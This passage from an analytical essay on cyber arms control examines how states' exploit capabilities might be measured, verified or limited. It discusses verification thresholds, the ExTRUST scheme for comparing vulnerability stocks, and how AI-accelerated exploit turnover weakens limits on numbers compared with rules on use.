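Smeets's list of people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation includes other things to measure, and in the interview he calls exploits perhaps the least important of the five for a military force. But counting people isn't much more informative. He says the number of F-35s and F-16s in an air force gives a rough idea of its strength, but "50 people or 500 hackers" means little unless you know their skills, which outsiders can't easily see and which fade without practice. Many of the staff in Germany's large cyber command, for example, do ordinary IT work.

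He also attaches little value to rankings of cyber power, or to whether a country has a cyber command. Smeets counted more than 40 states that had publicly set one up by 2022. The Dutch command had never deployed independently when he gave the interview. He would look instead at whether the law allows a force to operate in peacetime, how closely it works with the intelligence services, and how much it spends on cyber ranges, the simulated networks where operators practise. Many European ranges cost a few million, while the US Army is investing about a billion.

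Patches can't make a practice range useless, so these indicators remain valid when exploits turn over quickly. But they change slowly and could miss the effect of AI, because a small state could start producing hundreds of exploits with an open-weight model before it had changed its laws or built a range. Smeets prefers evidence from security companies' detailed reports on what a state has done. Such reports on Western states have become scarcer, partly because companies may not want to expose operations by their own governments, which can also be their clients.

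In *Verification in Cyberspace* (2024), Reinhold and Reuter of the Technical University of Darmstadt look for quantities that an inspector could measure from outside. Inspectors normally check where weapons are, how many there are, whether some physical property stays under a threshold, and who trades them. The researchers explain that these methods fail in cyberspace because data has no fixed location, anyone can copy it perfectly, and its owner can hide it in what looks like empty disk space. They think thresholds are the most promising of these methods.

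They suggest measuring a facility's power supply, cooling, network bandwidth, connections to other networks and maintenance staff. This has worked at least once, in 2013, when the security company Mandiant used the growth of network capacity in China as part of its evidence for the location of a Chinese military hacking unit.

Power and cooling look even more relevant if Heelan is right that computing will limit the production of exploits. But producing exploits may use too little of either to notice. At Epoch AI's figure of $1,000 per Firefox exploit, Marn's 400 exploits a year would cost $400,000 in computing. A government data centre that also ran ordinary AI services could do that much computing without a visible change in its power use. At $100,000 each, the total would be $40 million, which is harder to hide but still small next to what a large country spends on civilian computing.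 A fixed power limit would also become less restrictive over time because, as Reinhold and Reuter point out, the same electricity supports more computing each year.

It is easy to establish which models a state can access, but differences in access don't last long. Barry put open-weight models just six to seven months behind the best closed ones, so a state with early access to a closed model has an advantage for about that long, and more if it can also afford to run the model on a large scale.

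The rate at which a state produces exploits would be the best single measure, because it stays meaningful whether the state stores them or makes them on demand. Spending might be a rough substitute. Smeets argued in 2018 that the short life of cyberweapons leads to a different funding structure than conventional weapons have. A state that must keep replacing its exploits will have a recurring expense in its yearly budget, which an observer could see if the state publishes it. But to estimate the production rate from spending, the observer would also need to know how far AI had cut the cost of each exploit.

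Dual use also complicates measures of production, because the same work serves attack and defence. Penetration testers, for example, need working exploits, and a model that finds 400 flaws for an intelligence agency could find the same 400 for a software maker. An inspector who counted only the flaws found would have to ask what happened to each one, and the agency would have strong reasons not to answer.

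### Counting whole weapons

Inspectors could instead count complete weapons, each with its payload, controls and means of delivery. This total would be much steadier, because a state can replace an exploit that no longer works and keep the rest of the weapon. But it would be a poor measure of turnover, since the number of weapons could stay at ten while every exploit in them changed.

Counting cyber weapons requires first deciding which programs are weapons. In *Towards a Cyber Weapons Assessment Model*, Reinhold and Reuter propose seven indicators for this, based on 16 technical features such as whether the code is built for a particular target and whether its operators can control it. Applied to three known programs, the model classes Stuxnet as a weapon, along with TRITON, which attacked the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. It excludes Emotet because Emotet spread indiscriminately.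 US officials have called Emotet one of the costliest pieces of malware to hit local governments, so a count based on this model would leave out some very harmful programs.

By design, the model does not score weapons or provide a way to compare them. It also requires access to code or technical documents. Export authorities can demand these from a company that wants a licence, but nobody can make a foreign intelligence agency hand them over.

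### Comparing stocks without revealing them

Secrecy is the strongest objection to any count of exploits, since a state that shows an exploit to a rival may lose the use of it. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way around this, in which states find out which vulnerabilities they have in common and can then consider disclosing those to the makers of the affected products. A state loses less by giving up a flaw that a rival also knows, because the rival could use it too or may already have protected itself.

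Each state describes each of its vulnerabilities in a standard form that lists the type of weakness, the affected product and the name of the faulty function, then converts the description into a fixed-length code. The states then compare codes through multi-party computation, a joint calculation in which no state reveals its codes to the others. Each state learns only which of its own vulnerabilities another state also holds, not which state that is.

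The designers tested a calculation of the same size for five states with up to 500 entries each, and it took about 31 minutes. They consider this fast enough for governments, which might run it daily or weekly.

ExTRUST deliberately hides the size of each state's stock. Before the comparison, the states work out the largest number of entries any of them has, and the others pad their lists to that length with random dummy entries. Every state therefore learns the size of the largest stock, and if only two take part, the one with fewer entries learns the other's total. Otherwise the totals stay secret. This detailed technical proposal for reducing stockpiles therefore works without a count of each state's stock, which a conventional treaty would start from.

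Fast turnover would make the system less useful. States can't withdraw entries, so after five years the system would hold 2,100 from Marn, of which about 100 would still work. Most matches would concern flaws that makers had already fixed. The system would hold about 172 entries from Veld, of which 100 would still work, so Veld's matches would still be worth acting on. Old matches could have some research value because they would show how often agencies find the same flaws, which no public study has measured.

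The system may also miss a match because two analysts describe the same flaw differently. Reinhold and colleagues accept this because they worry more about false matches, which could persuade a state to disclose a flaw that nobody else had. They have not tested whether experts working separately would write matching descriptions.

AI might create a new problem, because a state could run a model over popular software, enter every flaw it found into the joint calculation and learn which of them other states held. The designers considered guessing attacks on an earlier version, and the final version prevents a state from testing guesses in private. But the calculation cannot distinguish an exploit that a state has kept for years from a bug that its model has just found.

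### What a limit on numbers would limit

Many specialists doubt that a treaty should use numbers at all. ICT4Peace's *Can arms control and disarmament contribute to a secure cyberspace* objects that a cyber build-up creates nothing tangible to count. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* suggests, not very hopefully, that the nearest equivalent to the old nuclear limits would be a cap on the number of hackers working for intelligence agencies. That cap would restrict less if models did more of the hackers' work.

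Suppose states could nevertheless agree on a limit of 100 stored exploits and verify it. The limit would restrict what a state could do on the first day of a war, whatever the turnover rate, but it would be much weaker in a long campaign. Over a year, Veld could use about 114 different exploits and Marn 500 without either ever exceeding the limit.

A limit on production would have the opposite flaw. If each state could make 100 exploits a year, Marn's stock would settle at 25, while Veld's would grow towards 690. To treat the two states equally, a treaty would need both limits, or separate ones for short-lived and long-lived exploits.

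In a companion chapter, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) mention treaties that set limits above what states already have, so that both sides can build up to a balance in a controlled way. With exploits, the two sides might reach the limit at very different speeds. If the limit were 150 and both states raised production by half, Marn would be halfway from 100 to 150 after two months and Veld after 4.8 years.

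Reinhold and Reuter (2022) also examine how arms control should prepare for cyber weapons that use machine learning, and whether the same technology could improve arms control. If limits on exploits depended on limits on AI computing, inspectors would face the same difficulty as with power use, since most AI computing has nothing to do with attacks.

In *Don't sanction cyberweapons — sanction how they're used*, Pleil (2024) argues for banning harmful acts instead of limiting the tools. Pleil, who worked with Reinhold and Reuter on the 2023 expert interview study *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, concludes that inspections would have to be so intrusive that many states would refuse them for fear of exposing their own defences. She thinks investigators can now trace attacks well enough to make a ban on certain acts workable. The UN's 11 norms for state behaviour in cyberspace already lean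 towards this approach, but they are voluntary and states often break them.

Rules about use would avoid the counting problem, and faster turnover could make them easier to check. Reinhold and Reuter propose that states keep tamper-proof records of their network traffic. Inspectors can't recognise a zero-day in these records while its flaw is secret, but they can search the old records once the flaw becomes public. If every exploit's life ended with its flaw becoming public, inspectors could check for half of Marn's exploits within about two months, but would have to wait nearly five years for half of Veld's. They would still miss exploits whose flaws a programmer had unknowingly removed, and attacks that the sender had disguised well enough.
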